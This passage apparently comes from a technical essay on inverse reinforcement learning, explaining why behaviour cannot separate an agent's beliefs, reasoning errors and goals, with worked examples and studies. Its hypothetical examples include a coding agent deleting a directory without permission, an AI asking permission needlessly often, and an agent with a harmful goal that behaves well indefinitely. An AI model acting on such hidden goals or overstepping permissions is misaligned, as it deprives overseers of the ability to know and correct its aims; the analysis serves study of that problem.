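$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function. We can therefore learn nothing from the policy alone about how much the agent values one state over another. They also point out that many IRL methods implicitly assume $v$ is constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

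Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ of the rewards remain free. This matches Magnac and Thesmar's result for a problem that does not change over time, where fixing the reference action's payoff in every state also means choosing $n$ numbers.

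The gap becomes much larger if the agent's beliefs are unknown, since any believed dynamics can then replace $p$ in the formula. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions. With known beliefs, the observer learns 30 numbers about 40 rewards, which leaves 10 free. Unknown beliefs about where each action leads add 9 unknowns for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 360 in all. Swapping the eager agent for the optimistic one is the special case in which the beliefs change and $v$ does not.

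Knowing the agent's beliefs helps, but not enough. If an observer knows that an agent believes the chance of success to be 0.5, it may still have a liking of 3 for proceeding and value success at 10, or have no liking and value success at 16. Cao and colleagues prove that data from a second, sufficiently different environment can settle such a question, up to a constant added to every reward. Say the agent values proceeding at 8 when the chance is 0.5 and at 11 when it is 0.8. If its liking is $\ell$ and success is worth $w$, then

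$$\ell+0.5w=8,\qquad \ell+0.8w=11,$$

which gives $w=10$ and $\ell=3$. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the answer. The calculation also takes 0.5 and 0.8 to be what the agent believes. If the observer does not know this, the new environment brings a new unknown along with the new equation. An agent with no liking, a value of 16 for success and beliefs of 0.5 and about 0.69 fits both observations.

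Some differences between reward functions are harmless because they do not change which behaviour is best, whatever the environment. Cao and colleagues give an example from Andrew Ng and others: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\beta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ changes when the agent receives its reward but leaves the best behaviour the same.

Other differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour in one environment but change it in another. A bonus of 3 for proceeding and a bonus of 6 that the agent receives only on success have the same average when the chance of success is 0.5. When the chance is 0.8, they average 3 and 4.8. Cao and colleagues average the reward over outcomes from the start, which loses nothing as long as the environment is fixed. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well, and show that this reveals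 important structure the averaged version misses.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

The proof assumes that the reward may depend freely on the state and the action. The substitute reward usually has to depend on both, because changing an agent's beliefs affects what it expects from some actions more than from others. The eager agent, for instance, likes proceeding itself, not any result. Researchers often rule out such rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as Ng and Russell did when they introduced IRL.

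This is a strong restriction if the observer knows the agent's beliefs. Whatever makes the agent prefer one action to another must then come from where the actions lead. For any action $a$ and a reference action $a_0$,

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the behaviour if and only if a single $v$ solves all these equations. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknown values, so the data can rule out a state-only reward. When a solution exists, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant, provided that no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action.

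Most of this is lost when the agent's beliefs are unknown, because probability still trades off against utility as it does in a single decision. Without likings, an agent in the example proceeds 73% of the time whether it gives success a probability of 0.8 and a value of 10 or a probability of 0.5 and a value of 16.

Requiring the reward to be the same for every action in a state helps little in general. For any state values whose highest exceeds the lowest by enough, there are beliefs that give each action the expected later value that its choice probability requires. With those beliefs, the formula from Cao and colleagues yields the same reward for every action in a state. If the most lopsided recorded choice is 73% to 27%, with $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, a gap of 1.12 between the highest and lowest values is enough. The restriction excludes an agent that simply likes to proceed, but it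 does not distinguish an agent that overrates its chances from one that cares more about success.

Its strength also depends on how the researcher describes the state. If the description includes what the agent has just done, such as deleting a directory without permission, then a reward for states can also reward actions. This is hard to avoid when a language model acts as an agent, because its earlier commands are usually part of the text it uses to choose the next one.

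### What happens when an observer wrongly assumes correct beliefs

Experience does not guarantee correct beliefs. Magnac and Thesmar note that an agent that always takes the best action never sees what the alternatives would have produced, so it has to learn about them from others whose hidden payoffs led them to choose differently. Magnac and Thesmar still call perfect expectations "quite a strong assumption".

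When the assumption is false, the error ends up in the reward. The observer sets the agent's beliefs equal to the true dynamics $p$ and, if nothing else restricts the reward, can fit the behaviour perfectly by adding

$$\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')$$

to the true reward. In the example, the observer credits the optimistic agent with a liking of 3 that it does not have. No further data from the same environment will expose the mistake. It shows up when the agent moves to settings where it knows the chance of success:

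| Chance of success, known to the agent | Predicted from the inferred reward | What the optimistic agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | proceeds 5% of the time | proceeds 0.2% of the time |
| 0.5 | proceeds 73% of the time | proceeds 12% of the time |
| 0.8 | proceeds 98% of the time | proceeds 73% of the time |

The opposite assumption is no safer. A developer who assumes the eager agent's goals are right will expect correct information to lower its rate of proceeding to 12%, but the rate will stay at 73%.

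Whether this matters depends on why the reward is being inferred. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who uses IRL to understand an agent's motives needs its real preferences, but someone who only wants to imitate the agent does not. Cao and colleagues make a similar point with Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model that fits behaviour under the old policy may fail under the new one. Suppose the optimistic agent is a human user, and a software company infers the user's reward in this way and builds an assistant with that reward and accurate beliefs. At a true chance of 0.5, the assistant will proceed 73% of the time, but the user would nearly always have asked if they had known the odds.

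Even a slightly wrong belief can cause a large error, because the formula multiplies the mistake in probability by the difference in value between the outcomes. Suppose two outcomes differ in value by 1,000 and the agent misjudges their probabilities by one percentage point. With $\beta=1$, the observer infers a liking of 10, which is enough to turn a 50/50 choice into one that goes the same way 99.995% of the time. This helps to explain Skalse and Abate's theorem about mild errors in the dynamics. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones.

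### Attempts to estimate beliefs and rewards together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, tried to estimate the missing quantities instead of assuming them. They defined a problem with three unknowns: the agent's reward, its believed dynamics and the true dynamics. Their method looks for the combination that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely, which means maximising

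$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The reward and the beliefs affect this sum only through $\pi$. If the researcher allows flexible enough rewards and beliefs, a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave $\pi$ the same. The sum is then also the same, so maximising it cannot favour the right pair over the altered one.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs were correct. A simulated agent crossed a satellite image divided into a grid. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in forest, so the agent had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. Its choices therefore gave information about both its reward and the dynamics, including the dynamics of moves it had rarely made.

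By using this information, the new method learned from fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods did, and it predicted behaviour better on a second image. However, the reward was strongly restricted, because it depended only on the state and had only two unknown weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal. The experiments did not include an agent with false beliefs about the forest.

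*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) suggests that people who perform a task badly may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of how their actions affect the world. The researcher first observes a person on tasks whose rewards are known, and finds the believed dynamics that best explain the person's actions. The researcher then keeps those beliefs fixed while inferring the reward on new tasks. In the example, an observer who knows that an agent has no liking for proceeding can work out that the agent believes the chance of success is 0.8.

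Even if the reward is known, a single task may not be enough to identify someone's beliefs. Their steps towards a target, for example, would fit the belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different rewards and required one set of beliefs to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. They sometimes also restricted the beliefs to outcomes that some action could actually produce.

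Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with false beliefs in a grid world. Standard IRL failed to recover the users' rewards when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but succeeded when given the beliefs that the new method had learned. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the rewards. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that it then usually struggles to find the correct beliefs. This is unsurprising, because different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the problem gets worse if the agent may also make arbitrary errors of reasoning.

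They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game where the player uses three engines to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. Each of the nine possible sites gave a task with a known reward. Most players found the game hard and crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game.

Reddy and colleagues then used these inferred beliefs to help the players. For each command, the software worked out where the craft would have gone under the physics the player seemed to expect, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. They also rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

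These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Nobody could compare the estimate with what the players actually believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system really works but plan with a simpler model because the full one is too demanding. Telling such players about the real physics might not help them much.

The method also depends on tasks whose rewards the researcher knows. That assumption is much less reasonable for an AI system whose goals are in question than for volunteers who have agreed to land between two flags.

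### Pessimistic beliefs and fear of error

A similar ambiguity can arise even when the observer knows what every outcome is worth to the agent. Christensen studies an agent that has a best guess about the probabilities, called its benchmark model, but fears that this guess is wrong. To be safe, it evaluates its decisions under a worst case that gives bad outcomes more weight. A number $\theta$ measures how costly it is to depart from the benchmark, so a low $\theta$ means a strong fear of error. The worst-case probability of each outcome is proportional to

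$$\text{benchmark probability}\times\exp(-V/\theta),$$

where $V$ is the value of that outcome to the agent.

Christensen proves that for every $\theta$ there is a benchmark that leads to the same worst case, so an economist who knows the agent's utility function, discount factor and worst-case probabilities still cannot recover the benchmark and $\theta$ separately. In an example about investors, records of the economy and asset returns fit a range of pairs of benchmark and $\theta$. The investors may expect low growth, or they may expect higher growth but distrust their forecast.

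The same thing happens with two outcomes. Suppose success is worth 10 more than failure. A pessimistic agent believes the chance of success is 0.5 and has no fear of error. A wary agent believes the chance is 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and has $\theta=7.2$. The wary agent's worst case multiplies the odds of success by $\exp(-10/7.2)\approx1/4$, which brings them down to 1 to 1. Each agent would therefore give up 0.5 for a small bet that pays 1 on success.

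The two agents behave differently when the stakes change. If success is worth only 5 more than failure, the factor is $\exp(-5/7.2)\approx1/2$ and the wary agent's odds become 2 to 1. It would now give up 0.67 for the bet, while the pessimistic agent would still give up 0.5. An observer who took 0.5 to be the wary agent's belief would wrongly predict that it, too, would still give up 0.5.

The distinction also matters for an AI system that asks for permission too often. If the real chance of success is 0.8, telling a pessimistic system that figure will correct its behaviour. A wary system already believes the figure, so it will keep asking unless it also has reason to trust the figure.

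## What follows if any reasoning error is allowed

The agents considered so far reasoned sensibly from their beliefs to their actions, apart from some noise. Real agents also make reasoning errors. The coding agent could have wanted to protect the customer records, known that the directory held the only copy, and deleted the directory anyway because it failed to infer that this would destroy the records. If an observer sets no limit on such errors, the same behaviour fits every possible goal, including the exact opposite of the agent's own.

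### Every reward fits every policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their proofs do not assume that the agent is human. They write the agent's policy as $\pi=p(R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and the planner $p$ contains all of its rationality and biases. To give the observer every advantage, they assume that it knows the environment and the agent's policy in every state, even states the agent has never visited. Any pair $(p,R)$ that yields this policy is a candidate explanation.

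The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores its reward function and always returns $\pi$. Observing $\pi$ therefore rules out only the planners that cannot produce it from any reward function, and leaves every reward function possible.

The result depends on letting the planner be any function. Watching the agent in more environments helps if it plans well and its beliefs are known, but it may not help here, because an unrestricted planner may err differently in each one.

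Choosing the wrong candidate can have serious consequences for anyone who acts on it, such as a company that builds an assistant to serve its users' inferred goals. The regret of the assistant's policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^*-V_R^{\pi}$. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be false. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

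The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Take the $R$ for which the best possible total, $M$, and the worst, $m$, are furthest apart. A policy that earns $G$ under $R$ earns $-G$ under $-R$, where the best possible total is $-m$. Its regret, the gap between the best possible total and what it earns, is therefore $M-G$ under $R$ and $G-m$ under $-R$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is half of that or more. If $M=10$ and $m=-6$, an assistant that earns 2 under $R$ has a regret of 8 under either reward, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret over the two. An assistant that confidently pursues $-R$ when $R$ is true has a regret of 16, the full $M-m$.

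*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which the reward is for being in one of two states, but the assistant does not know which. It can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half of the attainable value. This bound covers only the worst case and does not show how likely that case is.

### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

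Theorems like this often have little practical force, because a preference for simple explanations rules out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that a planner that ignores its reward and still returns the right action in a billion situations is about as simple as any explanation can be, even though it sounds absurdly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

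Suppose an agent deletes directories that are spare copies and asks before touching an only copy. The table gives five explanations of this policy and the reward each assigns to each action. The last three are the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Planner | Spare: delete | Spare: ask | Only copy: delete | Only copy: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
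| Anti-rational (seeks the lowest reward) | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Indifferent (ignores the reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (takes the highest immediate reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy (takes the lowest immediate reward) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The indifferent planner has the policy written into it and needs no reward. The greedy planner is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong remarked in a short talk that this amounts to saying that people are fully rational and that every decision of their lives was the best one available. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed.

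A short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, and another can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. If the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits to write down and the two programs together take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds even fewer bits, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

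Learning more about the policy does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows all of it. The five explanations predict the same action in every state. If someone discovers a new kind of state, the policy gets longer, and the same conversions produce the degenerate pairs from the longer policy.

The sensible pair could still be the simplest under these results. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a pair 200 bits more complex than another would be 2^200 times less probable. To conclude that the razor picks a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, but only informally, because they call a pair sensible, or "reasonable" in their wording, when it agrees with human judgements of rationality, which nobody has formalised.

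They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of this bias would have to include the size of the effect for each person and product. Second, judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

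Critics have replied that these reasons show only that the sensible pair is complex. The policy is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might apply something like the sensible planner to something like the sensible reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program and be slightly longer. The critics add that the argument would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where one could replace laws and starting conditions with a single "law" listing everything that happens.

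The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists can watch the same laws act on many different starting conditions, which helps them tell the two apart. Someone who watches a single agent sees its planner act on only one reward. But the critics are right that the conclusion depends on the conjecture, and whether the conjecture holds for an AI system is an open question. If training produced a network with separate mechanisms for predicting outcomes and for ranking them, the sensible pair of planner and reward could be the shortest description of what the network does.

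The answer also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it makes the conversions between pairs short. A language that also had the sensible pair as a built-in command would meet this condition, and in it their conjecture would be false. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) describes the same difficulty with laws of nature. Anyone can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where a theory is true, then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis's remedy was to allow only words for natural properties, but there is no agreed list of natural properties for minds.

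Limits on computation do little to rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. The indifferent planner runs the policy once, so it is as fast as the agent itself. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check every action against the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid these checks if it receives the reward as source code, finds the policy in that code and runs it. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is very simple.

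### Evidence from inside the agent

The theorems concern only what an agent does, so evidence about how it works can still distinguish its goals from its reasoning errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose.

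Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it makes her call when her chances are good or when they are bad. This works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" actually estimates that chance. For a brain or a neural network, the observer would first have to find that part and then justify the label.

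The agent's history is less direct evidence. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as efficient shortcuts in the environments where people evolved, which would give a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it depends on human goals being roughly the same as what evolution selected for. A developer who knows what reward a model was trained on has a similar problem, because the model may not have adopted that reward as its goal.

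### Normative assumptions

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs to know how probable the behaviour would be if the agent had that reward:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner, which an observer cannot learn from behaviour. Suppose an agent always presses a button that helps people. It wants either to help or to harm, and its planner either pursues its goal or works against it. If the observer considers the two planners equally likely, whatever the goal, the presses are no evidence of what the agent wants. If the observer is instead 90% sure that the planner pursues the goal, the presses are nine times as probable from an agent that wants to help as from one that wants to harm. More presses would not change this ratio, because a harmful goal with a planner that works against it leads to the same behaviour as a helpful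 goal with a planner that pursues it.

The 90% is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that the observer must supply because the data cannot establish it. They compare this to David Hume's point that statements about what is never imply a statement about what ought to be. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. Despite the word "normative", an assumption of this kind need not be a moral judgement. For example, the claim that an agent pursues its goals more often than it defeats them is about how the agent works, and studying its internal workings might support it.

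The result also limits Dennett's predictive test for beliefs, since every compatible pair predicts the agent's behaviour equally well. In a later post, *Preferences as an Instinctive Stance*, Armstrong says that Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to people in order to predict them, whereas he himself wants to learn their preferences in order to satisfy them.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, insists that the theorem is neither irrelevant nor a reason for general scepticism, and describes two possible outcomes. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or a case of anchoring marked as a bias, are enough for an algorithm to begin using psychology papers and novels as information about preferences. Without such examples, these texts are just more behaviour for it to predict, like the speeches of a dishonest politician.

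In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the algorithm's categories fail as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. Armstrong points out that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Making the algorithm more intelligent would not help, because the categories themselves would be wrong. Language models now use words like "bias" and "preference" much as people do, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario in the case of humans. It is less clear whether these human categories fit the models' own behaviour.

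Methods in everyday use also rely on normative assumptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between its outputs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that every such method assumes, explicitly or not, some account of how people choose. They tested whether they could influence people to express preferences in line with this account of choice, which would make the assumption true instead of replacing it.

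### An attempt to learn the planner from data

A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show why an observer needs to know what kind of errors a person makes, and they ask whether a neural network could learn this from data.

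Their network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, but this is not enough, since an agent that minimises $-R$ also plans consistently. They therefore tried two methods, each with a further assumption. The first assumes that the rewards are known for some tasks, trains the network on those tasks and then infers the remaining rewards. The second assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

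Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents were optimal, some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. They mainly measured the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. They also checked how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed.

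| Method | Reward earned, average over all agents | Moves predicted correctly, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume it is noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice. The method that assumed nothing about the agent's competence predicted the agent's moves best, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. The same was true for all five kinds of biased agent without noise. A developer who chose between explanations of an AI system's behaviour by predictive accuracy would have chosen this method's explanation.

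The methods that learned the planner did better on average than those that assumed one, but mostly because a wrong assumption about noise is so damaging. For the overconfident agent without noise, whose only error was a false belief about its moves, assuming optimality earned 87.5%, while learning the planner from known rewards earned 82.1%. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, whatever errors it makes on the way. Using a neural network as the planner also lowered performance. For the optimal agent, an exact planning model earned 98%, while the learned ones earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical method would have to combine flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

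If we know the form of an agent's error, its behaviour can tell us more about its goals than a perfectly rational agent's would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the two rewards near it are worth, so an observer learns nothing about their values from its path. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one that is.

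### When only the beliefs may be wrong

Even if an observer assumes that the agent reasons well and can be wrong only about the facts, its behaviour won't distinguish mistaken beliefs from goals unless there is some limit on what it might believe. Suppose button A helps someone 90% of the time and harms them otherwise, while button B does the reverse. One agent values help at 1 and harm at −1, and knows what the buttons do, so it presses A. Another values help at −1 and harm at 1, but believes the buttons' effects are swapped, so it also presses A.

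| | Wants to help, effects right | Wants to harm, effects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that A helps | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Value of B | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Presses A (with $\sigma=1$) | 83% of the time | 83% of the time |

Both agents plan without error. The substitution that works for any pair of beliefs usually has to reward particular actions, but here both rewards depend only on what happens to people, and one is the negative of the other. Alice's two possible motives have the same structure.

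Experience can correct false beliefs but not bad planning. Suppose the agent that wants to harm gives its swapped labels a probability of 99% and the true ones 1%. Each time it presses A and someone benefits, the odds of the true labels rise ninefold. After three such results, it gives the swapped labels a probability of only 12%, and if it judges each press on its own, it presses A 23% of the time. The agent that wants to help carries on as before. Even if the odds had started at a billion to one in favour of the swapped labels, ten such results would have led the harmful agent to favour the true ones.

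A few modest limits on beliefs rule out the reversal. The agent must see what its actions do. It must not start out certain, and evidence must move its beliefs in the right direction, in steps that do not shrink to zero. Its goal must stay the same and must not affect how it reads the evidence. The observer must also watch while the agent learns, or give the agent the evidence and see what changes.

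None of this would reveal an anti-rational planner. An agent that wants to harm, knows what the buttons do and always works against its own goal will keep pressing A for ever, because it has nothing to learn. To exclude such an agent, the observer has to assume something about the planner, at least that the agent tends to do what it expects to serve its goals.

The limits on beliefs also fail for outcomes that the agent never observes. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops a puzzle that Lewis sketched. Karl hits one end of a seesaw to send a pile of banknotes within reach. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks the world is normal, but he might instead believe that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and care about riches only in a world like that. Karl could update perfectly on everything he sees and never have to give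 up this belief, because both worlds would look the same to him. Williams shows that the puzzle depends on which theory of rational choice is assumed. The original version fails on Lewis's own theory, though Williams finds ways to extend it.

An AI system that recommends medicines but never learns what happens to the patients is in a more ordinary version of Karl's position. It could want to harm the patients but confuse the effects of two drugs, and so give good advice indefinitely. Clinical trial results would give it the missing evidence, and if it believed them, its advice would change.

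## Assumptions that let recorded choices separate beliefs from goals

The substitutions in the last three sections work because beliefs and goals can vary freely, so a change in one can always offset a change in the other. An observer who can rule out some of these changes learns more. Economists usually rule them out with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects beliefs but not goals, or goals but not beliefs.

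Agents A and B went ahead when the true odds of harm were below $1/(kL)$, where $L$ is how bad harm is for the agent and $k$ is the factor by which it misjudges the odds. Suppose such an agent clears old customer records from two servers. On the first it stops once the true risk exceeds 20%, so $kL=4$. On the second it stops at 33%, so $kL=2$. If losing the records is equally bad on either server, $L$ is the same for both, so $k$ must be twice as large on the first server as on the second, and the agent misjudges the odds on at least one of them.

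The two cut-offs do not show which server's risk the agent misjudges. The agent may be right about the first server and underestimate the risk on the second ($L=4$), or be right about the second and overestimate the risk on the first ($L=2$). To settle this, the observer needs an anchor, a situation in which the agent's beliefs are already known.

An observer can infer a belief more directly from a variable that changes the stakes but not the agent's beliefs. The eager agent put the chance of success at 0.5 and the optimistic agent put it at 0.8, yet both proceeded 73% of the time. If success becomes worth 1 more to each of them, the value of proceeding rises by 0.5 for the eager agent and by 0.8 for the optimistic one. The eager agent then proceeds 82% of the time and the optimistic agent 86%. To use this method, the observer must know how much the change is worth to the agent.

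### Beliefs revealed by an approaching deadline

An and colleagues use the time left before the agent's last decision as their variable, and they calculate from the agent's choices how the stakes change. As the last decision approaches, an action has less future to affect, but the agent's beliefs and its reward for each action stay the same.

Suppose a coding agent makes two decisions about a server, with $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$. Asking is worth 0 and, as everyone knows, leaves a working server working. Proceeding has its own immediate reward but may break the server, and proceeding on a broken server is worth −1. The task ends after the second decision. Two agents make the same first decision:

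| | Optimistic agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for proceeding on a working server | 2 | 2.83 |
| Believed chance that the server still works afterwards | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Proceeds at the first decision | 84% of the time | 84% of the time |
| Proceeds at the last decision, server working | 88% of the time | 94% of the time |

At the last decision, neither agent has a future to consider, so the observer can infer each agent's rewards from its choices. The observer can then use those rewards to calculate how much a working server was worth to the agent one step earlier. The first decision shows how strongly that future value deterred the agent, and the observer can infer the agent's belief from this.

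The method also works if nobody observes the last decision. For an action $a$ and a reference action $a_0$, the logit rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a_0\mid s)}=r(s,a)-r(s,a_0)+\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]V_{t+1}(s').$$

Subtracting the same equation for the previous period removes the rewards, because they do not change over time:

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a_0\mid s)}=\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]\Delta V_{t+1}(s').$$

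The change in $V$ is still unknown, but it obeys a rule of its own:

$$\Delta V_t(s)=-\Delta\log\pi_t(a_0\mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,\Delta V_{t+1}(s').$$

Combining the last two equations eliminates $V$ and leaves only choice probabilities, which the observer knows, and beliefs. With $J$ states, each period supplies $J-1$ equations for $2(J-1)^2$ unknowns. The observer therefore needs $2J$ consecutive periods, or six if there are three states.

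The equations contain only differences between beliefs, so An and colleagues also assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the reference action in at least one state. The observer must also know the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, and the two actions must lead to sufficiently different expected futures. To recover the rewards as well, the observer has to set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state, so Magnac and Thesmar's negative result still applies to the rewards.

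### Women's employment and what the estimates absorb

An and colleagues applied the method to 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60, each with at least six years of records in a long-running household survey. Each year the household decides whether the wife works, with an eye to how this will affect its income. Income is low up to $17,000, high above $150,000 and medium in between. As their anchor, they assumed that high-income households with a working wife have accurate beliefs. The other beliefs came out very far from the truth:

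| Income now, wife not working | Income next year | Believed chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | Medium | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| High | Low | 45.0% | 0.7% |

They then simulated what the same women would do if they knew the true chances. At age 55, the share working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% among women with low household incomes and from 63.0% to 64.6% among those with medium incomes. It would fall from 65.0% to 61.2% among those with high incomes. If these figures are right, a government that informed women about their income prospects would encourage some to work and discourage others.

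The estimate that households earning over $150,000 see a 45% chance of falling below $17,000 within a year is hard to believe. The method assumes that the reward for working is the same at age 40 as at 59, so if health or the taste for work changes with age, the effect will appear in the estimates as a difference in beliefs. Assuming rational expectations leads to the opposite error of attributing the effects of mistaken beliefs to preferences.

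The simulation also shows that behaviour reveals little about these beliefs, since correcting very large errors in them changes employment by less than four percentage points. Tests on artificial data support this. In one test with 2,500 simulated agents, estimates of a believed probability of 0.6 averaged 0.47, with a standard error of 0.39. The method recovered rewards much better, whereas assuming rational expectations made the estimates of three rewards wrong by 27%, 40% and 22%.

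If the problem has no end date, the choice probabilities do not change over time and there is nothing to subtract. An and colleagues then use an extra state variable $w$, such as a market price. They assume that the agent knows how $w$ changes, that $w$ and the main state $x$ evolve independently, and that the reward is linear in $w$:

$$r(x,w,a)=r_1(x,a)+r_2(x,a)\,w.$$

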